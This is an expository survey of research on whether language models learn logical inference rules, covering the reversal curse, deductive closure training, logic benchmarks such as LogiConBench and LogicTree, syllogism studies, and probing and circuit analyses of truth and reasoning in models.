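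When the training text repeated each description without paraphrasing it, accuracy on the easier version was about 0%. Once a tenth of the training examples were paraphrases, accuracy was clearly above the 2% that a model scored without fine-tuning. With 300 paraphrases of each description, models succeeded at the easier version and partly succeeded at the harder one, and larger models did better. The researchers later reported that models needed about ten or more paraphrases of every fact to combine two documents, and that they did not know why. Varied word order probably helps, as it did with Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, but the researchers doubted that it was the whole explanation.

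A model may also have to combine a new fact with an old one. If it learns that the British prime minister is now Rishi Sunak instead of Boris Johnson, it should also change its answer about who the prime minister's wife is. Akyürek, Akyürek and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Deductive Closure Training of Language Models for Coherence, Accuracy, and Updatability*. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on sets of 10 to 1,000 invented changes like this and asked questions that took several steps to answer. The model answered between 0.7% and 9% correctly, depending on the number of changes.

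More recent work suggests that a model can combine stored facts in some cases, for example when the text shows the same combination for someone else. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the text says that one man lives in Japan and speaks Japanese, and that Mike lives in Japan. The model may then answer that Mike speaks Japanese too. Their remedy for the reversal curse is similar. "Alice's husband" and "Bob" have the same name, and the text says that the wife of "Alice's husband" is Alice, so the model answers that Bob's wife is Alice. But people can live in Japan without speaking Japanese. The model has learned an association, which may or may not match what the facts entail.

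A model can also appear to deduce a conclusion when it is only following associations. After Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini on pairs of premises such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon", it chose the right conclusion more often than chance. They suggest that for some arguments, such as "All X include Y. All Y include Z", following the associations leads to the valid conclusion "All X include Z". If "all" becomes "some", the associations stay the same but the conclusion no longer follows. Gemini did much better when the premises were in the prompt.

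In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) reversed the chatbot experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on descriptions of three chatbots, then gave it a conversation with replies in the style of one of them and asked for its name. After replies in German, it could identify itself as Pangolin. It mostly failed with Albatross, which gives only wrong yes-or-no answers, and with Axolotl, which prefers words that begin with vowels. Axolotl's replies even made the model less likely to give that name. The models were better at describing the behaviour than at naming the chatbot. Like deduction, inferring the best explanation depends on finding the right stored fact, and here the model had to find it from the behaviour instead of the name.

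### Training on what follows

A model that can draw a conclusion from premises in a prompt can also write that conclusion down, and its developers can add it to the training text. Deductive Closure Training does this in four steps:

1. The model writes statements that a seed statement implies, and others that it contradicts.
2. The model estimates how likely each statement is to be true.
3. A program finds the most probable combination of true and false that respects the implications and contradictions.
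4. The researchers fine-tune the model on the statements that come out as true.

For example, suppose a model gives the seed statement "Whales are fish" a probability of 0.6 (the numbers here are invented). The seed implies "Whales have gills" (0.1) and contradicts "Whales are mammals" (0.95). If the seed is true, whales must have gills and cannot be mammals, and this combination has a probability of 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.003. If the seed is false, the most probable combination is that whales have no gills and are mammals, at 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.342. The program therefore rejects the seed, although the model gave it a probability above 0.5. When the seed comes from a trusted source, the program treats it as true and keeps only what is consistent with it.

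Akyürek and colleagues tested Deductive Closure Training on Berglund's questions about parents and children. After ordinary fine-tuning on who someone's parent is, Llama 2 7B answered 2.2% of the reverse questions correctly. Deductive Closure Training raised this to 48.3%. For the invented celebrities, accuracy reached only 10.7% or 15.7%, depending on the order in training. On the multi-step questions about changed facts, the version that also brought in related facts scored 41.7% with 10 changes but 12.3% with 1,000.

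Llama 2 wrote the additional sentences itself, so it could already turn "Jennifer Lawrence's mother is Karen Lawrence" into a statement about Karen Lawrence's child. It did not use that ability when it was trained on the original sentence. Akyürek and colleagues write that standard training gives high probability to the statements in the training data "but not necessarily these statements' logical consequences". A model can therefore learn a rule of inference from predicting text without also learning everything that follows from its stored facts by that rule.

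The method's effect on contradictions is harder to attribute to logic. The researchers tested pairs of incompatible claims, such as that Zendaya grew up in the United States and that she grew up in Scotland. Before this training, the model accepted both claims in 34.4% of pairs. Deductive Closure Training reduced this to 19.2%, but training only on seed statements that the model had rated as probably true reduced it almost as much, to 20.4%. A version that used contradictions but no implications did best, at 12.0%.

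Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, built the rules into the loss instead of the text. They call the resulting models LoCo-LMs. Take the rule that if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the first statement and q the probability that it gives to the second. Only a true first statement with a false second one breaks the rule, so the loss is

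loss = −log(1 − p(1 − q))

With p = 0.9 and q = 0.3, the loss is 0.99 in natural logarithms. Raising q to 0.9 reduces it to 0.09. Lowering p to 0.1 instead reduces it to 0.07, so a model could satisfy the rule by assigning a low probability to the statement that daffodils are flowers. The main versions of the method prevent this by also fixing the truth value of the first statement.

Models without this training can contradict themselves. Llama 2 70B answered "true" both when asked whether an albatross is an organism and when asked whether it is not. The table shows how different kinds of training affected the smaller Llama 2 7B. The average covers factual accuracy and five measures of consistency. The last column is the share of cases in which the model gave opposite answers to a statement and its negation.

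| Additional training | Average score | Opposite answers to a statement and its negation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| Facts only | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Implications | 0.66 | 0.01 |
| Implications and negations | 0.80 | 0.82 |

Training on more facts made the model less consistent. After training on implications, it respected 98% of them but gave nearly every statement the same answer as its negation. Training on negation alone improved several of the implication scores, but the model became reliable about negation only when trained on negation and implication together.

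Neither method can complete a deductive closure, because a closure is infinite. "Whales are mammals" entails "Whales are mammals or Paris is in Peru", and any other sentence could replace "Paris is in Peru". Akyürek and colleagues added a single layer of implications, and Calanzone and colleagues chose their constraints in advance. To draw other inferences, a model can write the relevant facts into its output and reason from them as it would from premises in a prompt, but it has to retrieve them first. If Daphne Barrington's name always came before her film's title in the training text, the model may not recall her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". It could list likely directors and check what it has stored about each, but this works only if the list includes her.

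## Benchmarks: consistency, content and which logic models follow

When a model cannot reverse a fact from its training text, it may lack the rule for doing so or fail to recall the fact. Logic benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, mostly avoid the recall problem by putting all the premises in the prompt. An answer can still be marked wrong for other reasons, such as an unclear question or a mistake in the answer key. The scores below come from models released between 2022 and 2025. Models have improved quickly since then, so a low score is not evidence that the same problem is hard for current models.

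### Listing every consistent combination

*LogiConBench* (2026) reports that two of the best models of 2025, GPT-5 and Grok 4 Fast, scored above 95% on several older tests of consistency. The paper's new benchmark includes a harder task, in which a model gets two to five statements and must list every combination of true and false that the statements can have together. A program builds the statements from logical formulas and random words, so general knowledge doesn't help.

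This item has the same structure as an example published with the benchmark, but with everyday content instead of letters:

- A: The shop is open or it is not Sunday.
- B: The shop is open.
- C: The lights are on and the shop is not open.

| A | B | C | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | False | Yes, if the shop is open |
| True | False | True | Yes, if it is closed on a Monday with the lights on |
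| True | False | False | Yes, if it is closed on a Monday with the lights off |
| False | False | True | Yes, if it is closed on a Sunday with the lights on |
| False | False | False | Yes, if it is closed on a Sunday with the lights off |
| False | True | False | No, because B makes A true |
| True | True | True | No, because C contradicts B |
| False | True | True | No, for both reasons |

A model has to give exactly the five possible combinations. GPT-5 (August 2025) did best of the 14 models tested, averaging 34% with three worked examples in the prompt and 29% with none. Grok 4 Fast came second with 12%, though it often ignored the required answer format.

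In a separate task, the model judges whether a single combination leads to a contradiction. GPT-5 did much better on this, partly because five statements have 32 combinations and one wrong judgment makes the whole list wrong. If a model judges each combination correctly with probability a, and its errors are independent, it will get the whole list for k statements right with probability a raised to the power 2ᵏ. The table compares this estimate with GPT-5's actual scores, all with worked examples in the prompt.

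| Statements | Combinations | Single verdicts correct | Complete lists, estimated | Complete lists, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 93.2% | 75% | 41.3% |
| 3 | 8 | 92.4% | 53% | 50.5% |
| 4 | 16 | 93.0% | 31% | 29.9% |
| 5 | 32 | 89.7% | 3% | 15.5% |

For three and four statements, GPT-5 did about as well as you would expect from its single verdicts. Oddly, it failed more often with two statements than with three, even though it had only four combinations to judge.

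Errors in the answer key may be part of the problem. The published example contains one, since it lists "false, true, false" as possible and "true, false, false" as impossible. That could be a slip in the write-up, because a program produced the real key. But the program, as described, checks only the links between neighbouring formulas, which can miss a contradiction. Suppose A were "The shop is open or the lights are on", with B and C unchanged. If A is true and B is false, the lights must be on and the shop closed, so C must be true. "True, false, false" is then impossible, but it breaks none of the links. The program uses only eight letters and many of its formulas contain four or more, so repeated letters must be common.

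If the answer key included impossible combinations, a careful model would leave them out and so seem to miss answers. GPT-5's errors fit this pattern. With five statements and no worked examples, 91% of the combinations it listed were in the key, but it listed only 57% of those in the key. When it judged single combinations, it agreed with the key on 97% of those labelled inconsistent and 78% of those labelled consistent. GPT-5 may also have missed real possibilities, and nobody seems to have measured how many labels are wrong. Another table published with the benchmark contains accuracies of up to 109%, so the benchmark's figures need some caution.

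### One logical form in five wordings

A model that has learned a rule should apply it however the premises are worded. He, Rong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Reasoning Quality in Large Language Models through Enhanced Chain-of-Thought via RL* with a set of problems called LogicTree. Each logical form appears five times with different sentences. The sentences within a problem are unrelated in topic, so only the logical form connects them. In one problem, the premises are that either a certain invertebrate has its anus on top of its body or coral reefs need light, and that the claim about the invertebrate is false. It follows that coral reefs need light. Another premise is that if coral reefs need light, olive oil is good for frying, and the argument continues from there.

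Qwen3-235B, from 2025, was the best of the existing models. The table shows how often it solved a problem and how often it solved all five versions of a form. Depth is the number of levels of reasoning in the problem. The last column shows how often it would have solved all five versions if its results on them were independent.

| Depth | Problems solved | All five versions solved | If results were independent |
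|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 2 | 83% | 65% | 39% |
| 3 | 66% | 30% | 13% |
| 4 | 71% | 50% | 18% |
| 5 | 46% | 15% | 2% |
| 6 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 7 | 25% | 5% | 0% |
| 8 | 7% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 53% | 32% | 19% |

If only the form mattered, Qwen3 would solve either all five versions or none, and the two averages would both be 53%. If its success on each version were independent of the others, it would solve all five 19% of the time. It actually solved all five 32% of the time, which is between these figures, so its success depended on both the form and the wording. The test set seems to have only 20 forms at each depth, so the figures in individual rows are rough.

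The drop at greater depths overstates how badly the model reasons. The deepest problems require seven verdicts, and an answer apparently counts only if all seven are right. A model that got each verdict right 68% of the time would get all seven right only 7% of the time. The prompt also lets a model answer "unknown", although every statement is either true or false given the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini (April 2025) averaged 26%, partly because it chose "unknown" so often. When it answered "true" or "false", it was right more often than the other models.

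He and colleagues also examined which rules the models named. DeepSeek-R1 (2025) most often named modus tollens, the rule by which "if it rains, the road is wet" and "the road is not wet" entail that it did not rain. It seldom named disjunction elimination, which draws a conclusion that follows from each of two alternatives, though a model can use a rule without naming it. The researchers suggest that this rule is harder to recognise or that the training text contained fewer examples of it. Fewer examples would fit the hypothesis that logic is a learned regularity, because a model should learn common patterns of argument better than rare ones.

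The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on about 8,000 such problems, using reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. The share of forms that it solved in all five versions rose from 1% to 41%, the highest of any model in the comparison. Its scores on two other logic benchmarks rose by only 2.5 and 4 percentage points, so much of what it learned may have been specific to LogicTree.

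### Valid arguments with absurd conclusions

A syllogism is an argument with two premises and a conclusion, such as "All mammals lay eggs. All horses are mammals. Therefore all horses lay eggs." This argument is valid because its conclusion would have to be true if both premises were. Someone who calls it invalid is probably judging the conclusion instead of the argument. People also make the opposite mistake. In 1983, the psychologists Evans, Barston and Pollard found that people accepted invalid syllogisms with believable conclusions about 90% of the time.

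*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* uses twelve groups of four syllogisms written for the study. The four syllogisms in each group are about the same three things and cover every combination of valid or invalid form with believable or unbelievable conclusion. A later version of the 2022 study compared people with five models from 2022 and 2023, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5. The people and all five models judged validity more accurately when it agreed with believability. The main error was accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion was believable.

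The models differed in how much they relied on logical form. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model relied more on believability than on validity. GPT-3.5 and the larger PaLM 2 models recognised most valid arguments but also accepted several invalid ones. When the researchers replaced the nouns with invented words, the PaLM 2 models still responded to the form, while GPT-3.5 and Chinchilla tended to label every argument valid.

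The study also used the Wason selection task, a puzzle from 1968. Four cards show D, F, 3 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. Checking it requires turning over the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose the D and the 3, and in an earlier study fewer than half of the mathematicians solved this kind of puzzle. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, and the cards show "beer", "soda", 25 and 16. The models also did better with realistic rules than with arbitrary ones, and they generally did better than the human participants.

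The researchers offer two explanations for content effects in models. The models may have copied mistakes that people make in writing, or they may have learned that believability helps to predict text, since most of what people write is believable. After "All mammals lay eggs. All horses are mammals. Therefore all horses", the form of the argument makes "lay eggs" more likely, but nearly all the other training text about horses makes it less likely. A good predictor would use both. On the second explanation, we should expect content effects if a model learns logic as one regularity among many. They would then be evidence against the model having learned rules that apply whatever the content, though it could still have learned something about form.

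Newer models seem less affected. In one *LogiConBench* experiment, the researchers filled the same logical structures with common knowledge or with statements that contradict it. This made little difference to how well the models listed consistent combinations. The models usually translated the sentences into symbols first, which removes the content before it can mislead them. Rewriting the stiff sentences in more natural English also had almost no effect on large models but clearly lowered the scores of small ones. However, the task doesn't involve judging whether a conclusion follows, so models are less likely to go wrong by accepting something merely because it is true. A direct comparison would require testing the same models on the 2022 syllogisms or new ones like them.

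### Unicorns and existential import

Some arguments are valid in one system of logic and invalid in another. For example: "All hairy animals are mammals. All unicorns are hairy animals. Therefore some unicorns are mammals." Traditional logic, which goes back to Aristotle, accepts this argument. It reads "all S are P" as implying that some S exist, which logicians call existential import. Modern logic reads the sentence as a conditional:

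- All S are P: ∀x (Sx → Px), meaning that anything that is an S is also a P.
- Some S are P: ∃x (Sx ∧ Px), meaning that at least one thing is both.

If there are no unicorns, nothing can be a counterexample to "all unicorns are hairy animals", so the statement is true in modern logic. Both premises can then be true while the conclusion is false, so the argument is invalid. With the conclusion "all unicorns are mammals", the argument would be valid in both systems.

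Syllogisms have 256 possible forms, of which traditional logic accepts 24. Modern logic accepts 15 of the 24 and rejects the other nine because they require something to exist that the premises do not say exists. In five of the nine, it is the subject of the conclusion, and in the other four, it is something described by one of the other terms. An example of the second kind is "All unicorns are magical. All unicorns are animals. Therefore some animals are magical." The conclusion follows only if there are unicorns, and the existence of other animals is not enough.

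Zang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *A Syllogistic Probe*, used these nine forms to test which logic language models follow. They created 200 sets of three terms, half with a subject that exists and half with one that does not. They put each set into all 24 forms, in English and in Chinese, which gave 9,600 arguments, or 2,400 for each combination of language and kind of subject. The models had to classify each argument as valid or invalid.

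The researchers gave every model two scores. If a is the share of the 15 forms that a model accepts and b is the share of the nine that it accepts, then

traditional score = (15a + 9b) / 24

modern score = (15a + 9(1 − b)) / 24

All 24 forms are valid in traditional logic, so a model that answers "valid" every time gets a traditional score of 100% and a modern score of 62.5%. The smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, did this in English, so its perfect traditional score is no evidence that it knows any logic. Including some of the 232 forms that are invalid in both systems would have exposed this problem.

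It is more informative to look at the two groups of forms separately. The table does this for English arguments about subjects that exist.

| Model | Year | Accepts the 15 forms | Rejects the 9 forms | Modern score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 2025 | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 99.7% | 1.9% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 99.9% | 17.1% | 68.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2025 | 94.1% | 28.8% | 69.6% |
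| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2025 | 100% | 80.0% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | 2025 | 100% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 2025 | 100% | 97.3% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Llama 3.3 could be following traditional logic or accepting almost anything. The models lower in the table treat the 15 forms differently from the nine, so they must be responding to some difference between them. GPT-5 separated the two groups perfectly in both languages, whether or not the subject existed.

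Traditional logic is as rigorous as modern logic if one states its assumption that every term applies to something. Zang and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe the move from traditional to modern logic as an evolution towards more rigorous reasoning. The traditional assumption also fits ordinary speech well, since someone who says that all of Ana's children are asleep normally implies that Ana has children. Modern logic drops the assumption, a convention that logicians and mathematicians adopted because it suits their work. A corpus can use either convention consistently, so consistency does not determine which one a model should follow. A model can learn both, and its answer to a question about validity that doesn't specify a convention may depend on how it interprets the question.

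The wording of the prompt affects the answers. For the scores in the table, the prompt began by asking the model whether it thought the three terms were empty, meaning that they applied to nothing. This draws attention to the point on which the two systems differ. Without the question, Qwen3-235B's modern score fell from 99.9% to 89.2%. The researchers report results without it only for open models, so the hint may have contributed to GPT-5's perfect scores.

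### Thinking before answering

The thinking version of Qwen3-8B writes out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. In English, with subjects that exist, this raised the modern score from 69.6% to 97.7%. Zang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning, which developers use to train models to think in this way, pushes them towards modern logic. The pattern is less consistent across the full set of Qwen3 models.

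| Qwen3 model | With the question about empty terms: not thinking | Thinking | Without the question: not thinking | Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 69.6% | 97.7% | 66.3% | 87.1% |
| 14B | 71.0% | 87.5% | 65.7% | 77.6% |
| 32B | 70.5% | 84.5% | 66.0% | 74.8% |
| 30B-A3B | 98.5% | 86.1% | 86.6% | 77.3% |
| Next-80B-A3B | 99.6% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 92.5% |
| 235B-A22B | 99.9% | 97.8% | 89.2% | 91.1% |

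Thinking raised the modern score of the first three models by 9 to 28 points. Of the other three, which already scored high without it, only the largest improved, and only when it was not asked about empty terms. Size does not explain the pattern, since the 8-billion-parameter model scored higher with thinking than the 32-billion-parameter one. Zang and colleagues suggest that the 30B model is close to a turning point between the two logics, where long reasoning can make it revert to traditional logic. Alternatively, longer thinking may make a model more likely to consider both conventions and then have to pick one. The scores count only final verdicts, so they cannot show which explanation is right.

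Prompting the ordinary Qwen3-8B to think step by step had less effect, raising its modern score only to 72.6%. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored 88.5%. Three smaller models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's output copied its way of writing out reasoning but not its verdicts on these nine forms. They scored between 62% and 66%, about the same as a model that always answers "valid".

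The argument from consistent text is mainly about base models, and their results were mixed. The base version of Qwen3-8B accepted 84% of the arguments in the 15 forms and 57% of those in the nine, so it made some distinction before any later training. In Chinese it made almost none, accepting about 95% of both. The base version of Qwen3-30B-A3B accepted 99% and 97% in English, but after further training without thinking, it separated the two groups almost perfectly. Llama 3 70B accepted only 38% and 34%, because it tended to call everything invalid. These models had therefore learned little from prediction alone about which of the 24 forms depend on existence. They may have learned enough to pick up the distinction quickly later, or the later training may have supplied it. Getting the models to answer was also part of the problem, because some base models gave many responses that the researchers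 could not classify.

### Verdicts that change with the subject

Validity depends only on form, so in modern logic the nine forms are invalid whether or not the subject exists. The subject's existence made no difference for GPT-5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview's modern score in English, however, fell from 99.0% when the subject existed to 64.0% when it did not, because it accepted about 96% of the arguments in the nine forms when they were about things like unicorns. Claude Sonnet 4.5's score fell from 92.5% to 78.4%.

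Common sense would suggest the opposite. If we know that horses exist, we can reasonably conclude from "all horses are mammals" that some horses are mammals, and the inference becomes doubtful only with unicorns. Zang and colleagues suggest that it is harder to think of a counterexample when there are no instances to imagine. Gemini may also have judged the argument as if it were part of a story, since statements about unicorns usually come from stories, in which unicorns do exist. Whatever the cause, this is a content effect, although it has nothing to do with whether the conclusion is believable.

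The researchers also counted for how many of the 24 forms each model gave the same verdict on all 100 sets of terms. In English, with existing subjects, Qwen3-8B was fully consistent on only one form without thinking but on 18 with thinking. GPT-5 was consistent on all 24. Qwen3-0.6B was too, because it always answered "valid", so this measure is useful only together with accuracy.

Error rates varied by form. Qwen3-4B generally accepted the nine forms, but it often rejected two of them, including "All P are M. All M are S. Therefore some S are P." Someone who understood why modern logic rejects this argument would reject the unicorn argument for the same reason. Zang and colleagues think the model may have learned some forms better because they are more common in the training text. If so, its knowledge of logic is at least partly a collection of separate patterns.

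### What correct answers reveal about a rule

Højer's definition of obeying a rule allows for a small error rate and a small sensitivity to wording, so we can use it to interpret these tests. If a model answers n randomly chosen questions without an error, we can be 95% confident that its error rate on such questions is below about 3/n. For GPT-5's 9,600 answers, this bound is about 0.03%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the answers involve only 24 forms and 200 sets of terms and are not independent. Even so, GPT-5 behaved as if it followed a rule for these forms, whatever the content. In that limited setting, it passes the second of the three tests for having learned a rule.

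A perfect score does not show which rule the model followed, because at least two methods give the right answer for all 24 forms. Logicians have named each form, such as Barbara or Celarent, and textbooks list which are valid in modern logic. A model could recognise the form of an argument and look up the verdict in a memorised list. It could also work out what each premise means and search for a situation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false. Only the search would also work for an argument with five premises, which the list does not cover.

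LogiConBench's generated problems are valuable despite their faults because nobody has published a list of verdicts for its random combinations of formulas. GPT-5 was right about 90% of the time on single combinations of five statements, even by an answer key that may contain errors. It cannot have reached that score by memorising verdicts, so it must have worked most of them out in some way. However, it was much less reliable on these problems than on syllogisms.

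Failures are also ambiguous, because a model that has learned a rule can still make mistakes on a long problem, answer "unknown" too readily or follow a different convention from the one used to mark its answers. If a test used traditional logic as the standard, GPT-5 would lose marks on all nine forms and Qwen3-0.6B would score 100%.

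## Evidence from inside models and from their training documents

GPT-5's perfect score on syllogisms could come from a general method or from a memorised list of valid forms. Researchers can investigate this by examining a model's internal activity or by tracing which training documents contributed to its answers. Both approaches require access to the model itself, so most of this work uses open models that are much weaker than the best current systems.

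### Probes, interventions and circuits

For each token in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. Probes, like those used on the invented biographies, predict properties of the text from these numbers. Most of the probes below are linear, meaning they compute a weighted sum of the numbers. The weights define a direction in the space of possible lists. A successful probe shows that the information is present and easy to extract, but not that the model uses it.

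An intervention changes part of a model's internal activity as it runs. Researchers often record a component's activity on an altered prompt and insert it into a run on the original prompt. If the answer shifts towards the one for the altered prompt, the component helps to cause the answer. This evidence is stronger than a probe's, but it applies only to the kind of prompt tested.

A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task. In the studies below, these components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling it, which should destroy the model's ability to do the task, and by disabling everything else, which should leave that ability intact. A circuit that passes both tests explains one way the model can do the task, but there may be others.

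### Searching for truth through consistency

A statement and its negation cannot both be true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used this fact to look for a truth direction without telling the probe which statements were true. They gave a model each yes-or-no question twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No". If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe gives to the two versions being true, its loss is

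loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. The second term prevents the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten sets of questions, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy did not fall.

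The method works only if few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can achieve zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could assign a probability of 1 to the "Yes" version and 0 to the "No" version if the question contains the letter "z", and the reverse if it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is zero.

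Farquhar and colleagues tested whether training would still favour truth over such arbitrary properties by adding either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. The probe was supposed to learn whether a review was positive, but its accuracy fell to chance, 50%. In many runs it instead separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts perfectly. In a more realistic version, it learned the opinion of Alice, a character mentioned in the prompt. The result resembles Krestnikov's finding that models do not prefer the truth to most coherent false rules, because in both cases consistency rules out some possibilities without identifying the truth.

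In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) used labelled statements instead. They took the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model's average activity on true statements about cities and subtracted its average activity on false ones, with negated statements in both groups. Adding the resulting direction to the model's activity on false statements about Spanish words had an effect of 0.85, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the model labelled these statements true as confidently as it did true ones. Subtracting the direction from its activity on true statements had an effect of 0.97.

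The direction therefore captured something cities and Spanish vocabulary have in common. It was not simply how likely the text was, since Llama 2 assigns "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in". Ravfogel and colleagues attribute such directions to errors clustering in training text, an explanation that would apply to both topics.

### Negation, "and" and "or"

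If a truth direction reflects the meaning of a whole sentence, a probe trained on plain statements, such as "Paris is in France", should also work on negated ones, such as "Paris is not in Australia". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on six topics and counted any better-than-chance result as a success.

| Model | Topics on which the probe handled negation |
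|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0 of 6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5 of 6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, trained to follow instructions | 6 of 6 |

Probes trained on simple statements also beat chance on pairs of statements joined by "and" or "or" in Llama 3.1 8B, though "or" was harder on three topics. Beating chance is a low standard, so these results are better evidence of which models represent negation at all than of how reliably they do so. The directions come from training. When the researchers gave the same network random parameters, the probes performed close to chance even on plain statements.

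Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, examined every layer of a similar 8-billion-parameter model. By the fourth of its 32 layers, a probe could separate true from false statements about cities almost perfectly. But between layers 4 and 10, the same kind of probe got negated statements almost exactly backwards, rating "The city of Paris is not in France" as truer than "The city of Paris is not in Australia". Marks and Tegmark had suggested that a direction can reflect how closely two things are associated, which may explain this result. Paris and France are closely associated whether or not the sentence contains "not".

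The probe began to classify negated statements correctly in the middle layers, and it also worked for two statements joined by "and". The model seems to retrieve the association first and process "not" later, as one would expect if it were negating a retrieved fact.

The probes did much worse on statements that require counting, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. They also failed on sums with several operations. Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the model itself could answer these questions, so it may not have worked out the answers, or it may have represented them in a way that a linear probe on the last token could not detect.

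### Information that the model may not use

Marks and Tegmark's interventions show that two probes can be about equally accurate but differ in how closely they match what the model uses. In addition to the truth direction they found by subtraction, they found one with logistic regression, a standard way of training a classifier. The two directions were about equally accurate on the same statements about Spanish words. But adding or subtracting the logistic regression direction changed the 13-billion-parameter model's answers much less, with effects of 0.33 and 0.52, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 for the other direction.

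Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found the same problem with more general directions. They trained probes on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, facts within fiction, ethical judgments, and logical truths such as "If A implies B and B implies C, then A implies C". In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others. The model's internal activity for logical truths therefore has something in common with its activity for facts about the world.

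The researchers then extracted a direction that separated truth from falsehood across all their material, and added it to the activity of a smaller Llama model as it answered factual questions. This reduced the odds of the right answer relative to a wrong one by about 7% on average. Adding directions specific to one kind of material raised those odds by about 5%. Both effects are small, and a test of factual knowledge may favour the specific directions. Still, Ying and colleagues suggest that a general truth direction could be a combination of narrower ones that the model actually uses. If so, a probe that finds a general direction would not show that the model relies on a single notion of truth.

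### Reasoning as a path

Truth directions concern single statements, whereas validity depends on how statements are connected. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Reasoning*, studied these connections by recording a model's internal state after each step of an argument. If yₜ is the state after step t, the change at that step is

Δyₜ = yₜ − yₜ₋₁

The successive states form a path. To use invented numbers in two dimensions instead of thousands, the path for an argument about the weather might be (10, 1), (10, 3), (11, 3), and the path for one about finance might be (2, 7), (2, 9), (3, 9). The paths are far apart, but both change by (0, 2) and then by (1, 0).

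Zhou and colleagues wrote arguments with the same logical structure about different topics and in different languages. In Qwen and Llama models, the internal states depended mainly on the topic, but the changes between states were more alike for arguments with the same structure than for arguments about the same topic. The curvature of the path through these states, or how sharply it bent, followed the same pattern. When the researchers shuffled the steps of the arguments, the changes became much less similar, but the states remained similar.

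They conclude that predicting text can lead a model to represent logical form. The results fit that conclusion, but arguments with the same form also tend to have words like "if" and "therefore" in the same places. Shuffling disrupts this pattern too, so we can't tell from it whether the model responds to the logic or to the words that usually signal it. The similarity across languages makes a response to particular words less likely, but words for "if" may have similar representations in different languages. Researchers would need to intervene on the changes to show that they affect the model's conclusions.

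### A circuit for one inference

*A Implies B* (2024) reports such interventions for a short logic problem. The prompt gives two rules, "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". It then states that A is true, B is false and D is true, and asks for the truth value of C. After a few worked examples, the model should write a short proof that begins "A is true". The researchers studied how Gemma 2 9B chooses the first word, "A", because its incorrect proofs always went wrong at that word.

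They identified 13 attention heads that work in four steps:

1. Rule-locating heads start from the C in the question and find the rule that has C as its conclusion. One of them puts over 85% of its attention on that part of the rule.
2. Rule-moving heads carry this information to the end of the prompt, where the answer will begin.
3. Fact-processing heads look for the relevant fact. One puts about 60% of its attention on "A is true".
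4. Decision heads focus on the "A" in that fact, which the model then writes.

To test the whole circuit, the researchers used a second prompt with a question about E instead of C, so the proof should begin with "D". They ran the original prompt but gave every head outside the circuit the activity it had on the second prompt. If the 13 heads are enough, the model should still be more likely to output "A" than "D". The table shows this tendency on a scale where 1 is the model's normal level and negative numbers mean "D" is more likely.

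| Heads with their normal activity | Preference for the right answer |
|---|---|
| All 13 | 0.94 |
| All but the rule-locating heads | −0.97 |
| All but the rule-moving heads | −0.40 |
| All but the fact-processing heads | 0.17 |
| All but the decision heads | −1.11 |
| None | −1.00 |

The 13 heads preserve nearly all of the preference, and losing any of the four groups removes most or all of it. To test the first step, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which doesn't affect the answer, and recorded the signals each head uses to select a position to attend to. They then inserted these signals into the run on the original prompt. This should make a head that locates the rule about C attend to the wrong position, and the intervention did hurt the answer most when applied to the rule-locating heads.

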